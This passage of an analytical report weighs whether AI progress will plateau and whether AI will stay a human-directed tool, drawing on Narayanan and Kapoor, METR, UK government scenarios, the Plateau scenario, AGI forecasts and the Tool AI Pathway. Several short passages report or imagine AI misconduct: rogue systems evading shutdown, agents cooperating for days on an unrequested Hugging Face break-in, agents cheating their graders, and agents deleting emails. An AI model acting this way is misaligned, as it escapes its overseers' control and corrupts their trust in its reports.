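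The measurements do not show a plateau either. According to Infobae, METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop Anthropic's progress over the following 12 months, though its researchers had changed their minds several times and had little confidence in the conclusion. Naam's data show growth continuing, but more slowly than forecasters predicted. New models can also disappoint. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #197* in December that OpenAI's newer GPT 6.2 Astra was intelligent but had become less useful in many ways, though this is only one person's impression of one model.

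Repeating the test by Kirgis and colleagues would be more informative. If agents kept failing to answer new research questions for several years, while their engineering improved and developers tried different ways of training them, the case for a lasting ceiling would be much stronger. If they began to produce answers that the original authors accepted, the ceiling would look temporary. Two papers from the summer of 2026 are too little evidence to decide between these possibilities.

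## AI as normal technology: slow effects whatever the capability

A forecaster can expect society to change slowly without assuming that AI agents will stay bad at research. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to keep improving but think its largest effects will take decades.

"AI as Normal Technology" counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. The paper uses the word to reject the picture of AI as a separate species with plans of its own, and views AI as a tool that people can and should control. It presents this as a median expectation and attaches no probabilities to it.

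*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) explains that Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow effects even if capabilities advance rapidly, so neither a weak new model nor a breakthrough is evidence for or against their view. Some readers thought they were predicting a plateau. Interest in their original essay surged in 2025 after OpenAI released GPT-5, which disappointed many people, and Narayanan and Kapoor found this strange.

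### From a new method to reorganised work

Narayanan and Kapoor divide progress into four stages. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people start using the products, and organisations eventually rearrange their work. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank talk, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, give an example and a measure for each stage. The last column below adds some causes of delay that he and Kapoor describe.

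| Stage | Example | Measure | Causes of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around the same popular ideas |
| Product | An AI code editor | Trials with professionals | A product has to be reliable as well as capable |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps | Surveys | People take time to change their habits |
| Reorganised work | Extreme personalisation | Economic statistics | Firms, laws and norms have to change |

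A benchmark score is evidence about the AI method and very little else. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% of bar exam takers, but a lawyer's daily work isn't answering exam questions.

Turning a method into a product can be quick if the system can practise safely. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, needed only a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software let them drive in harder conditions and collect better data. This took more than twenty years because the cars could not safely learn by crashing. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a debate with Narayanan, Ajeya Cotra says that developers have to wait for the data and that people may not want to be test subjects. Much of what an organisation knows is also unwritten, so developers may have to repeat the process in each industry, or even in each firm.

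The last stage can take longest. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had little effect on measured productivity. Electric power by itself didn't make factories much more efficient. The gains came after owners redesigned their buildings around production lines, gave workers more autonomy, and changed how they hired and trained people.

If AI's effects are slow whatever its capability, the day someone builds an AGI matters less than people expect. Narayanan and Kapoor argued this in May 2025 in *AGI is not a milestone*. The atomic bomb was a milestone because nobody could doubt that it had worked and it immediately affected a war. They expect AGI's arrival to be less clear and its effects to be slower. The day after a company announced AGI, its customers would still have the same contracts, habits and legal duties.

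### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to change one's environment. A very capable system has little power if it has no money and no access to other machines. They think capabilities will probably increase indefinitely, so they want to prevent a loss of control by limiting how much power capable systems get. People who worry about superintelligence tend to think this will fail, so they try to make sure powerful systems have safe goals.

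They don't want a person to approve every action. Like Gwern, they expect the reviewer would end up approving decisions without checking them, or the firm would lose to a less careful rival. They prefer regular audits, live monitoring, automatic cut-offs, permissions limited to what the task needs, and actions that people can reverse. They expect that as AI does more of the work, more jobs will consist of specifying what AI should do and checking that it does it, much as factory workers now oversee assembly lines.

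"AI as Normal Technology" argues that firms will mostly do this in their own interest, and gives self-driving cars as an example. Waymo was cautious and became the market leader, while Cruise was more aggressive, had worse safety outcomes and lost its licence. The paper gives social media as a counterexample, because it is hard to trace a social harm to one company's algorithm and competition has pushed firms in the wrong direction. The paper leaves military AI out of its analysis.

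This idea of a tool is looser than the strict reading of the tool assumption, which requires people to choose or approve each action. If a city let AI run its pumps all winter, with automatic cut-offs and a monthly audit, Narayanan and Kapoor would say that people were in control, but the arrangement would not meet the strict requirement.

The controls also have to work. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their 2025 guide that controlling AI without first giving it safe goals didn't seem particularly hard. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is evidence against this, but it isn't decisive because OpenAI had reduced its usual safeguards.

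### How fast AI is spreading

People disagree even about how quickly firms and households are adopting AI now. Those who think adoption is very fast point out that 40% of American adults used generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, compared with 20% for personal computers after three years. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that opening a free chatbot is much easier than buying a computer, and that the comparison ignores how much people use AI. According to Narayanan's slides, the 40% adoption rate amounted to only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. He puts the resulting gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that an hour of work with AI produces about a quarter more than an hour without it.

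Those data are from 2024. More recently, the US Census Bureau has asked businesses whether they use AI. About 18% said yes in November 2025 and 22% in July 2026, according to figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok reported in August 2026. If the share kept rising by half a point a month, it would take almost ten years to reach 80%. But the Bureau asked only whether a firm uses AI at all, so a firm where one employee drafts emails with a chatbot counts the same as one that has reorganised itself around AI.

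McKinsey's August 2026 survey, *The state of AI in 2026*, found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect on earnings was still 37%. This supports the idea that use comes well before profit, though it relies on companies' own judgement of what caused their earnings. It would also miss a company whose gain had grown from 1% to 5%, because it would have answered "yes" in both years.

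Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied successive stages of software production. According to MIT Sloan's September 2026 summary, AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. Amdahl's law could explain much of the gap. If coding is 36% of the work behind a release and becomes 2.8 times as fast, the whole job takes 0.64 + 0.36/2.8, or about 77%, of the original time, so a team can release 30% more. Some of the extra coding activity may also have been wasted.

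Radiology provides a test over a longer period. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Narayanan's slides show that the profession is projected to grow for decades, and he says the reason does not seem to be any identified skill at which radiologists still beat AI.

The evidence so far favours slow diffusion across the whole economy, but it mostly concerns AI that people have to learn to use. A system that could learn the job by itself might spread very differently.

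### What very fast growth would require

Carter Powis (2026), a climate scientist, spent two years examining what would have to be true for AI to change everything, and whether it is true. The Institute for New Economic Thinking at Oxford published the result, *Return from Erewhon*, as a discussion paper. Powis works "from the boundaries inward", asking, among other things, what even an arbitrarily advanced AI could never do, whether that matters, and how people would still contribute economically after AI had automated knowledge work. He doesn't argue that AI will fail to be transformative.

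Economists have a fairly precise condition for when growth would keep accelerating. Some inputs to production, such as machines and computer chips, are things that an economy can make more of by investing. Others, such as land and human labour, are not. Let α measure how much output depends on the first kind, so that doubling those inputs multiplies output by 2^α. The economy can also spend more on research. On one estimate, doubling research effort eventually improves technology enough to multiply output by about 2^0.32. Doubling both therefore multiplies output by

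2^(α + 0.32).

Growth accelerates if output rises by a factor of more than 2, which requires α to be above 0.68. If α is 0.4, output rises by a factor of only 1.65, and each round of investment does less to pay for the next. If α is 0.75, the factor is 2.10, and each round more than pays for the next. AI could raise α by replacing human labour with something that firms can buy more of.

This calculation is a simplified version of one by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* objects that their threshold can be as low as 0.68 only if new knowledge fully offsets the diminishing returns from adding more machines and chips. The economist Philip Trammell has a related complaint in Epoch AI's *Economics of AI*, that discussions of explosive growth rely too heavily on a model in which only a shortage of research inputs, mainly researchers,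 holds technology back. If research also has to wait for experiments, a million artificial researchers would speed it up much less than the model predicts.

Even if AI could do almost any job, α would rise only as far as firms used AI to replace labour. A law requiring human judges would limit that rise, as would patients who insisted on human nurses. So the growth model also depends on diffusion, even though it has no variable for diffusion.

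Physical limits, such as the one set by waste heat, don't depend on anyone's choices. People use about 20 terawatts of power, and nearly all of it ends up as heat. If energy use grew at 30% a year along with the economy, after about 16 years this heat would warm the planet as strongly as the carbon dioxide people have added so far. At 3% a year, it would take about 140 years. A capable enough AI could postpone the problem by making the economy more efficient or running it on sunlight, but it could not eliminate the heat.

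### Could AI speed up its own adoption?

*AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues, also came out in April 2025. It forecasts that AI will transform the world within about a decade, with progress speeding up sharply once AI automates AI research.

They point out, in a good reply to the comparison with electricity, that an electric motor couldn't redesign the factory. They expect AI systems that can learn, adapt and work together at least as well as top human experts, which they call "humans in the cloud". A firm doesn't usually have to rebuild itself to take on a good new employee; it explains the job and provides a laptop. An AI that could learn from colleagues, find out the unwritten rules and write any missing software could remove many of the obstacles to its own adoption.

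AI companies could also benefit long before anyone else. They can use a new model as soon as it works, their employees already know how to use it, most of their work is digital, and no regulator has to approve the change. METR's rough estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before suggests that this early benefit has already begun. AI could therefore get much better while most firms still aren't using it. The Census figures can't rule this out, because they average over the whole economy and the acceleration would begin in a handful of companies.

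Narayanan and Kapoor answered in their 2025 guide that better technical design can't remove obstacles that lie outside the AI. A new drug still needs trials in patients, however quickly AI invents it, and a firm can't let AI make decisions that the law reserves for a person. This argument works well for medicine but much less well for software or mathematics, where a computer can do most of the testing. They acknowledged that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this would be more likely if AI automated the research that produces better AI (recursive self-improvement).

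### What the two sides agree on

In November 2025 the two groups published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agree that AI is a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and more cheaply. They also agree that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if companies developed and deployed it within the next decade.

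Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect slow effects at every level of capability. They think strong AGI is unlikely to be developed in a laboratory, because it would have to learn from the world, which would limit how fast it could learn. Steve Newman asks in *Lab vs. Life* whether AGI can be developed "in an ivory tower". Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least the next 50 years. This is a forecast about capability, so their position depends more on what AI can do than it first appears to. But they accept that AGI might come gradually, so their position doesn't require that it never arrive.

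When they signed the statement, Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI was 2030, Thomas Larsen's 2033 and Lifland's 2035. All five authors agreed that strong AGI probably wouldn't arrive before 2029. They also said they wouldn't be that surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris by the end of 2029.

They expected AI to score very highly on existing tests well before then, and named ARC-AGI-3 as one that it might master by 2027 or 2028. GPT-6 Astra had nearly mastered it by September 2026, at least with OpenAI's own software. The statement's description of AI before strong AGI as mostly a tool, unable to work autonomously for long periods, has held up less well. Within six months, METR's highest time horizon was at least 16 hours, though whether this counts as a "long period" is debatable because the statement doesn't specify a number.

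The two groups agree more on policy than on forecasts. Both want independent audits, whistleblower protections, and governments with enough technical expertise to follow what AI companies are doing. Both also say that current AI should not control critical systems autonomously, and that rapid AI improvement in secret would be dangerous.

### What changed in 2026

In a 2026 interview with Yascha Mounk (*Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*), Narayanan still expected AI's effects to take "decades, not months or years".

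Narayanan and Kapoor did start to give recursive self-improvement more attention. In 2025 they said that AI research was nowhere close to it, and that they didn't discuss it much because it wouldn't remove the external obstacles. In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a new research organisation in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* and made measuring progress towards recursive self-improvement one of their main aims. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and plan to keep testing whether agents can do open-ended research, as Kirgis and colleagues did that summer. They want these tests to provide early warning in case their view is wrong.

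Kapoor and colleagues also put more emphasis on removing obstacles. They accept that clinical trials would delay the benefits of AI-designed drugs, but want to know whether trials could be made faster without losing their value. Delays caused by institutions can change when the institutions do, and if reforms like this succeed, AI will spread faster than electricity did.

### Slow diffusion in a scenario to 2100

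A scenario writer can use this argument without assuming that AGI is impossible or that AI progress will stall. Suppose AI eventually makes the economy 50% larger than it would otherwise have been. If this took five years, it would add about 8.4 percentage points to annual growth, compared with about one percentage point if it took 40 years. The slower change would still be big by historical standards, but governments and workers would have much more time to adapt.

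If AI follows electricity and takes 40 years from 2025 to show its full effect, the economy would have reorganised around it by 2065, with 35 years of the century left. Slow diffusion is therefore a reason to expect gradual change over the next two decades, but it is a poor reason to leave AI out of climate scenarios that run to 2100.

How long people keep doing work that AI might take over also depends on why they still do it. *Lizka's Shortform*, a series of posts on LessWrong, distinguishes between poor performance, lack of trust, a preference for people, slowness to adopt AI and laws that protect human jobs. Firms that are merely slow will probably catch up within a few decades, or lose business to those that have. A preference for human teachers or a legal requirement for human judges could last as long as parents or voters support it. A scenario in which people still do much of the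 work in 2090 needs lasting reasons like these, or AI that still can't do the work.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't try to forecast that far ahead. They write that they "do not know" what comes after the world they describe, and compare themselves to people at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have prepared for an industrial world but could not have predicted computers.

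## Official and think-tank scenarios in which AI progress slows

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to keep improving, but governments also have to plan for the possibility that it improves much more slowly. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) gives British officials two such scenarios to test their policies against. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, has written another, called Plateau. These scenarios describe what a slowdown might involve, but neither organisation attached probabilities to them.

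### Five British scenarios for 2030

The office built its scenarios from six uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, how widely companies and countries share access to it, how secure it is, how much people use it, how many workers it displaces, and how well countries cooperate. Each scenario has a score from 1 to 5 for each uncertainty.

| Scenario | AI compared with people at cognitive tasks | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Displacement | Cooperation |
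|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Better at a minority | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | Better at a minority | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | Equal to most people at most tasks | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | Equal to most people at most tasks | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | Better than experts at virtually all | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

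(An annex gives Slow Burn a 2 for access, but the narrative gives it a 3.)

AI progress slows, continues or takes off, depending on the scenario. The office's glossary defines AGI as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at or above human level. By that definition, AGI arguably exists by 2030 in every scenario except Slow Burn and Open Frontier.

AI continues to improve in all five scenarios, even those two. A capability score of 1, the bottom of the range the office considered plausible, still means AI substantially more capable than that of 2026.

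Officials don't have to use all the scenarios. The Department of Health and Social Care wanted to know how the health system would deploy advanced AI, so its adaptation assumed such AI would exist and used only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. This left the department without a test of what happens to a hospital plan if the AI it relies on is never developed.

### Slow Burn: agents with supervisors

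In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028 because computing power is short, current designs reach their limits, and there is too little good data about many specialised jobs. A fall in the market for AI companies, also in 2028, bankrupts many start-ups and slows British growth for a while, without causing a recession. The surviving developers concentrate on selling what they already have.

Even in this scenario, AI writes nearly all code by 2030. In fields where a computer can check the answer, it completes tasks that would take an experienced person days. It is about as good as a competent human assistant at well-specified work, but skilled people remain better at strategy, negotiation, setting goals and judgements about values. AI also has trouble producing new ideas and retaining skills it learns on the job.

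AI therefore remains short of general, but it does more than answer questions. The Government Office for Science describes groups of agents that plan work, delegate parts of it to one another and check the results. In its scenario, many office workers manage several agents and check on them periodically. For example, an engineer might ask for a maintenance schedule for a city's pumping stations and leave the agents to work out the steps. One would read the logs, another would draft the schedule and a third would correct it.

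In Slow Burn, legal liability, public opposition and unreliable systems often lead employers to restrict what agents can access and do. These restrictions do more to keep AI a tool than the slowdown does. Agents still sometimes surprise their operators by deleting emails or documents.

### Open Frontier: the same capability with fewer restrictions

Open Frontier has the same capability score as Slow Burn, and much of its description of AI is word for word the same. Here the slowdown comes from export controls and conflict in East Asia, which limit the supply of chips. The main difference is that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have nearly caught up with the models that companies keep to themselves. Businesses can adapt open-weight models cheaply and often give them considerable access and autonomy. Growth and job losses are both higher than in Slow Burn.

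Users can also remove the safeguards from an open-weight model. AI systems in Open Frontier run hacking campaigns that last for weeks, and operators occasionally lose control of a system altogether. Some of these rogue systems run vast numbers of copies, accumulate resources and evade attempts to shut them down.

The scenario doesn't explain in detail how AI that struggles with open-ended tasks could do this. The break-in at Hugging Face makes part of it believable, since agents that were weak at open-ended research still cooperated for days on something nobody had asked them to do. Surviving for months while people tried to shut them down would be much harder.

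AI is equally capable in Slow Burn and Open Frontier, but how independently it acts differs greatly, depending on who has copies of the models and what those holders permit the models to do. A planner who expects progress to slow therefore can't conclude that AI will act only when people tell it to.

The office does not present either slowdown as permanent. In its outlook to 2040 for Slow Burn, developers keep looking for new designs, and the office warns that slow progress could leave institutions unprepared for a sudden breakthrough. In Open Frontier, it says transformative AI may arrive during the 2030s.

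### How the slow scenario changed between 2023 and 2026

The Government Office for Science built its first set of scenarios in 2023 and published them in its *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* (2025). In the slow scenario, "AI Disappoints", AI in 2030 still struggles with multi-step tasks such as complex reasoning and usually needs close human supervision. Some people use "semi-autonomous" agents, but only those who have overcome the practical difficulties. The turning point is an "AI bust" in 2025, after which investors move their money to fusion energy and quantum computing.

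The office also showed the scenarios to 32 members of the public, who preferred this one. One participant liked that "society is still here, and jobs are still here".

The bust didn't happen. According to the 2026 report, capital spending by the largest technology firms more than doubled between 2023 and 2025, and AI had already gone from passive chatbots to agents that could plan and carry out long tasks. By 2026, AI had passed the level that officials had imagined as disappointing for 2030.

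When the Government Office for Science replaced AI Disappoints with Slow Burn, it explained that AI was unlikely to "conclusively disappoint", because companies could find new uses for existing systems even if capabilities stopped improving quickly. It lowered that scenario's adoption score from 2 to 1, and the capability score of the scenario that became Open Frontier from 3 to 1. A capability score of 1 now describes AI that writes nearly all code, whereas in 2023 it described AI that struggled to complete multi-step tasks, so the lower score is not necessarily more pessimistic.

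### Plateau and its two endings

The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* describes a scenario called Plateau, in which AI settles into useful but narrow applications. The scenario assumes that developers run out of high-quality data, so more computing power brings much less improvement; that agents stay unreliable at long tasks; that businesses take years to adopt AI; and that investors stop paying for ever larger projects.

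The scenario begins in mid-2025, when specialised agents become common in accounting and programming, while general-purpose agents get lost in "online rabbit holes". By late 2026, progress has slowed further, and developers concentrate on smaller models that run on phones and laptops. In early 2027, a fictional company, FrontierAI, bets on one last training run, using five times the computing power of any earlier public model.

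In the ending called A Bright Winter, the new system is only slightly more reliable. AI shares crash and many start-ups close, but people keep using the products they have. Doctors learn to cross-check an AI's diagnosis, and scheduling assistants have fixed rules against double-booking. By 2029, most people see AI as just another tool.

In the other ending, Decentralised Mayhem, the training run succeeds, and the system can work reliably for much longer. A rival releases a similar model that anyone can download, with protections against harmful modification. In December 2027 a group of researchers breaks those protections. Automated attacks then hit shops, logistics networks and local governments. Governments ban the open release of the largest models, but they can't recall the copies already in circulation.

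In Decentralised Mayhem, AI progress slows for about a year but doesn't really plateau. One successful experiment ends the slowdown, and agents then do a great deal of damage. AI remains a tool in only one of the scenario's two endings, even though the scenario was written to show AI progress stalling.

This doesn't mean that each ending has a 50% chance. The Centre for Future Generations says it began with nine developments that would either happen or not, which gives 2⁹, or 512, combinations. It then discarded those it found inconsistent, implausible or less relevant to policy. For example, it left out futures in which powerful open-weight models do no large-scale harm, because misuse was more useful for policymakers to study, not because it thought those futures unlikely.

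### Plateau's dates and what happened

The centre finished the scenario in April 2025, so events have already tested much of it.

The Plateau scenario was right that coding agents would be a routine part of software teams by mid-2026. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged that May, though this figure is self-reported and covers only one AI company.

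In Plateau, agents also learn to trick the programs that grade them, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. In the scenario, this keeps agents from becoming more capable. But OpenAI's agents were capable enough to spend days cooperating to cheat, so a tendency to cheat can make agents less trustworthy without making them weak.

The centre counts AI research as automated once AI could make the whole research process at least three times as fast, and this doesn't happen in the Plateau scenario. METR's central estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which is below that threshold, although METR's range extended to three times as fast and the two measures aren't identical.

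The predictions about money and progress were much less accurate. In Plateau, funding for huge data centres is getting harder to find by early 2026. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year, up 77%. A European company was also supposed to have almost caught up with the leaders by the end of 2025, but the Government Office for Science's 2026 report lists only American and Chinese companies as dominating the most advanced development.

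Epoch AI combines many tests into a single capability index. The best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, slightly faster than Epoch's reported average of 14 points a year since September 2024. Progress had therefore not slowed by autumn 2026, when it stalls in the Plateau scenario.

Plateau's dates were wrong, which is a reason to stop using it to describe the 2020s. But the causes it gives for a slowdown might still occur later, if data or money runs short.

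### What could cause a plateau?

Money is the most obvious limit. The Government Office for Science expects the largest training runs to cost over $1 billion by 2027. If that cost tripled every year, a rate chosen only for illustration, one run would cost $27 billion in 2030 and $729 billion in 2033, about as much as the four companies together planned to spend on everything in 2026. Spending can't grow that fast for long, though better chips and training methods can get more out of each dollar.

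Disappointing progress can also reduce investment, which slows progress further. The first set of British scenarios raised this possibility in 2023. Investment has continued so far, but it can fall much faster than a power station can be built, and both Slow Burn and Plateau depend on such a fall.

Developers also need electricity, chips and fast connections between chips. The Centre for Future Generations cites an estimate by Epoch AI that a training run of 10²⁹ operations would be feasible by 2030 if current trends continue. The Centre puts the largest run of 2024 at about 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations, so training runs could grow about 200-fold. These physical limits alone therefore needn't stop progress before 2030, but a war over Taiwan could, because Taiwan makes more than 90% of the most advanced chips.

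Data may run out sooner. The amount used to train leading language models has multiplied by 2.7 each year, and before 2030 developers may have used up all the public text that people have written. At that rate, finding ten times as much text would delay the shortage by only two years and four months. Developers can generate artificial data or let models practise on tasks that a computer can check, but neither works as well for a task with no clear right answer, such as choosing a flood policy.

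Reliability is a problem for long tasks because mistakes accumulate. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has only a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of completing 100 steps without an error. At 99.9%, the chance is 90%. So agents can remain useless for long tasks until they are very reliable, but a small further improvement can then make a big difference. Agents that notice and correct their mistakes need less accuracy at each step. The growth in METR's time horizons suggests that developers have been improving accuracy, error correction or both.

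### Ord and LeCun on the limits of present methods

The philosopher Toby Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+", according to a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum discussion of his series on AI and computing power. One reason to expect this is that companies had a one-time chance to expand reinforcement learning, in which models practise tasks, without using much more computing power overall. When reinforcement learning used 1% of the computing power for training, doing ten times as much of it increased the total by only 9%. Once it uses half, doing ten times as much makes the total 5.5 times as large.

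Epoch's index shows no slowdown up to September 2026, but this doesn't contradict Ord's forecast, which is about 2027 and later. Better algorithms could also get more capability from each unit of computing power. The cheap increases are a good reason to doubt that the pace of 2025 and 2026 will last, but slower growth could still lead to AGI.

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Yoshua Bengio, raises a more basic objection in Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026), calling large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He has long argued that AI needs to learn how the physical world works, largely from video and other sensory data, so it can predict the effects of its actions.

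GPT-6 Astra's success at unfamiliar games counts against a strong version of this view, because the system worked out rules that nobody had explained. LeCun could answer that small games on a screen are nothing like the physical world, and that agents still failed at open-ended research in 2026. But even if he is right, his argument would show only that AGI needs a different method, which he is trying to develop. It gives little support to the idea that AI will never become general.

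The Government Office for Science says AGI could come well after 2030 if current designs have fundamental limits, or before 2030 if developers can keep extending them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio chaired, progress by 2030 could plausibly slow or plateau, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically.

### When forecasters expect AGI

Scenarios don't include the probability of a lasting ceiling, but some forecasters estimate it. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026 and published the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). It also surveyed superforecasters, who have unusually good records at predicting events. Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, has two questions about AGI with definitions that are much easier to meet. The Metaculus dates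 below are from July 2026.

| Forecast | What AI must do | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Institute's experts | Outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Institute's superforecasters | The same | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | Pass a conversation test, a language test and school mathematics, and learn an old video game | August 2028 |
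| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | Pass a harder conversation test, exams in many subjects and programming problems, and assemble a model car | October 2032 |

The institute's dates are easy to misread because they leave out the possibility that AGI doesn't arrive this century. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. If it does happen, there is a 50% chance that it happens by 2050. That gives

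0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4,

or about 40% by 2050, another 40% between then and 2100, and 20% for no agreed AGI this century. The total doesn't pass 50% until around 2060. (This is rough, because it combines the median answers to two questions, and the same expert may not have given both.)

These numbers imply a fairly steady risk that AI will pass the ceiling on generality. A risk of about 2.2% each year would leave a 60% chance that the ceiling still holds in 2050 and a 20% chance that it does in 2100. This is close to the 2% a year used earlier to show how an assumption can be fairly safe for a decade but poor for a century.

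The 20% is probably too high for the whole tool assumption. That assumption also requires AI to stay confined to tasks that people direct, so it can't be more likely than the ceiling alone. The institute's standard for AGI is also higher than matching people across nearly all cognitive work. An AI as good as an average accountant, engineer and lawyer would exceed the ceiling but still fall short of the best tenth of each profession. In another 2026 publication, on the future of AI research, the institute said that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

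However, forecasters have no track record on AGI, and a panel can't know about obstacles nobody has found. The forecasts are better evidence that informed people disagree by decades than that the chance is exactly 20%. But they make it hard to treat a century without AGI as the obvious default.

### What a plateau to 2030 would show

By the experts' estimates, there is about a 92% chance that AGI will not arrive by 2030. If it doesn't, the chance of no agreed AGI by 2100 would rise only slightly, from 20% to about 22% (0.20/0.92).

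A real plateau would be stronger evidence than the mere absence of AGI, because a slowdown is more likely if there is some lasting obstacle. Suppose a plateau by 2030 has a 60% chance if AGI isn't coming this century, but only a 30% chance if it is. (Both figures are invented.) Seeing one would then raise the chance of no AGI this century from 20% to

(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 1/3.

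That is a significant change, but AGI would still be twice as likely as not to arrive by 2100. Researchers would have seventy years left to find new methods, and chips could become cheaper in that time. Funding for AI collapsed in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, and both times the field recovered within a couple of decades.

The cause of the plateau would matter more than its length in judging whether AI had reached a lasting limit. A plateau caused by a war that cut off the supply of chips, as in Open Frontier, would be almost no evidence of what AI could do once factories reopened. A market crash would be only slightly more informative. The evidence for a lasting limit would be much stronger if progress stopped while developers had plenty of money, chips and data, and had tried several quite different methods without success.

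## Scenarios of societies that keep AI under human direction

AI could stay limited because progress plateaus, or because people choose to limit it even if developers know how to build something more general and more independent. In August 2025 the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports work on emerging technologies, published the Tool AI Pathway, a scenario of a society that makes this choice. The scenario runs to 2035. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote it after interviewing researchers, and the institute's *Two new AI futures mapped out* offers it as a starting point for criticism, not as a prediction.

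### What people build and what they hold back

Foresight Institute's *AI Pathways* describes a Tool AI Pathway in which developers concentrate on advanced systems that people can control, many of them narrow. The idea is that such systems could provide many of the benefits people hope to get from AGI. Developers only partly limit generality and agency, building tools without "too much" of either.

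That allows a lot of automation, and the scenario includes fleets of robots and automated factories. Nobody approves each movement of a robot arm, so this society would probably fail the strict reading of the tool assumption, in which people choose or approve the actions. It could still pass a looser reading if people decide what the factories make.

In science, the tools speed up progress without replacing human judgement. For example, a program might rank 10,000 possible battery materials, and a team of chemists would choose twenty to make and test. Government works on the same principle. The Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *How We Keep Humans in Control of AI (with Beatrice Erkers)* (2025) describes tool AI as prioritizing human oversight and democratic control, and discusses how much speed might be given up for safety.

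Work changes more, and national and regional funds that own shares in the robots, factories and computing infrastructure pay citizens a dividend. Suppose a country has 50 million adults and its automated companies earn $500 billion a year. A fund that owned a tenth of them could pay each adult $1,000 a year. Paying $20,000 would take $1 trillion a year, twice what the companies earn. The dividend could therefore replace wages only if automated companies earned a very large part of the national income and the public owned much of them.

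Poverty remains a problem in the scenario. One commenter on the institute's announcement thought that AI would raise demand for physical jobs by automating office work, and that this should lift most people out of poverty, at least until robots fill those jobs too. That might happen soon in a society with fleets of robots.

The institute's ideas about energy appear in a companion scenario, the d/acc Pathway, which favours decentralised and defensive technology. In it, communities own solar panels and batteries that earn money by stabilising the grid and can disconnect from it during a failure. Software predicts demand and moves loads between the grid, batteries and electric vehicles, which narrow AI can do. Only richer communities can afford several days of backup power. The same commenter objected that batteries are still far too expensive for storing days' worth of electricity, a problem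 that better load-balancing software won't solve.

### A temporary stage

Nearly every expert interviewed for the project preferred a tool AI future, "at least for the near term". This surprised a commenter, because only one of 39 people in a survey on the Effective Altruism Forum had voted to ban AI agents, though that survey implied a permanent ban. The project's team replied that people saw tool AI as a great solution but "mostly interim", and might have reacted very differently to a permanent one. Tool AI would let society adjust and prepare, and people could still develop AGI later.

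Economists call this option value. It exists here because people can build AGI after waiting but may be unable to undo a disaster. Suppose that building AGI now has a 10% chance of ending in permanent disaster and that ten years of preparation would cut this to 4%. If AGI's benefits would otherwise last 500 years, building now gives an expected 0.90 × 500 = 450 years of them, and waiting gives 0.96 × 490 = 470. Over 100 years, the figures are 90 for building now and 86 for waiting. (All these numbers are invented, and they leave out what people would lose in a disaster besides the benefits of AGI, which is a further reason to wait.)

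The result also depends on using the ten years well. If nobody prepares, the risk stays at 10% and waiting gains nothing.

A temporary arrangement is easier to reach than a permanent one, because a few leading companies and governments might cooperate for a decade. However, many people who want tool AI for the next decade expect to move beyond it, so their support makes the tool assumption more believable for 2035 but hardly more believable for 2100.

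### Aguirre's limits on AI

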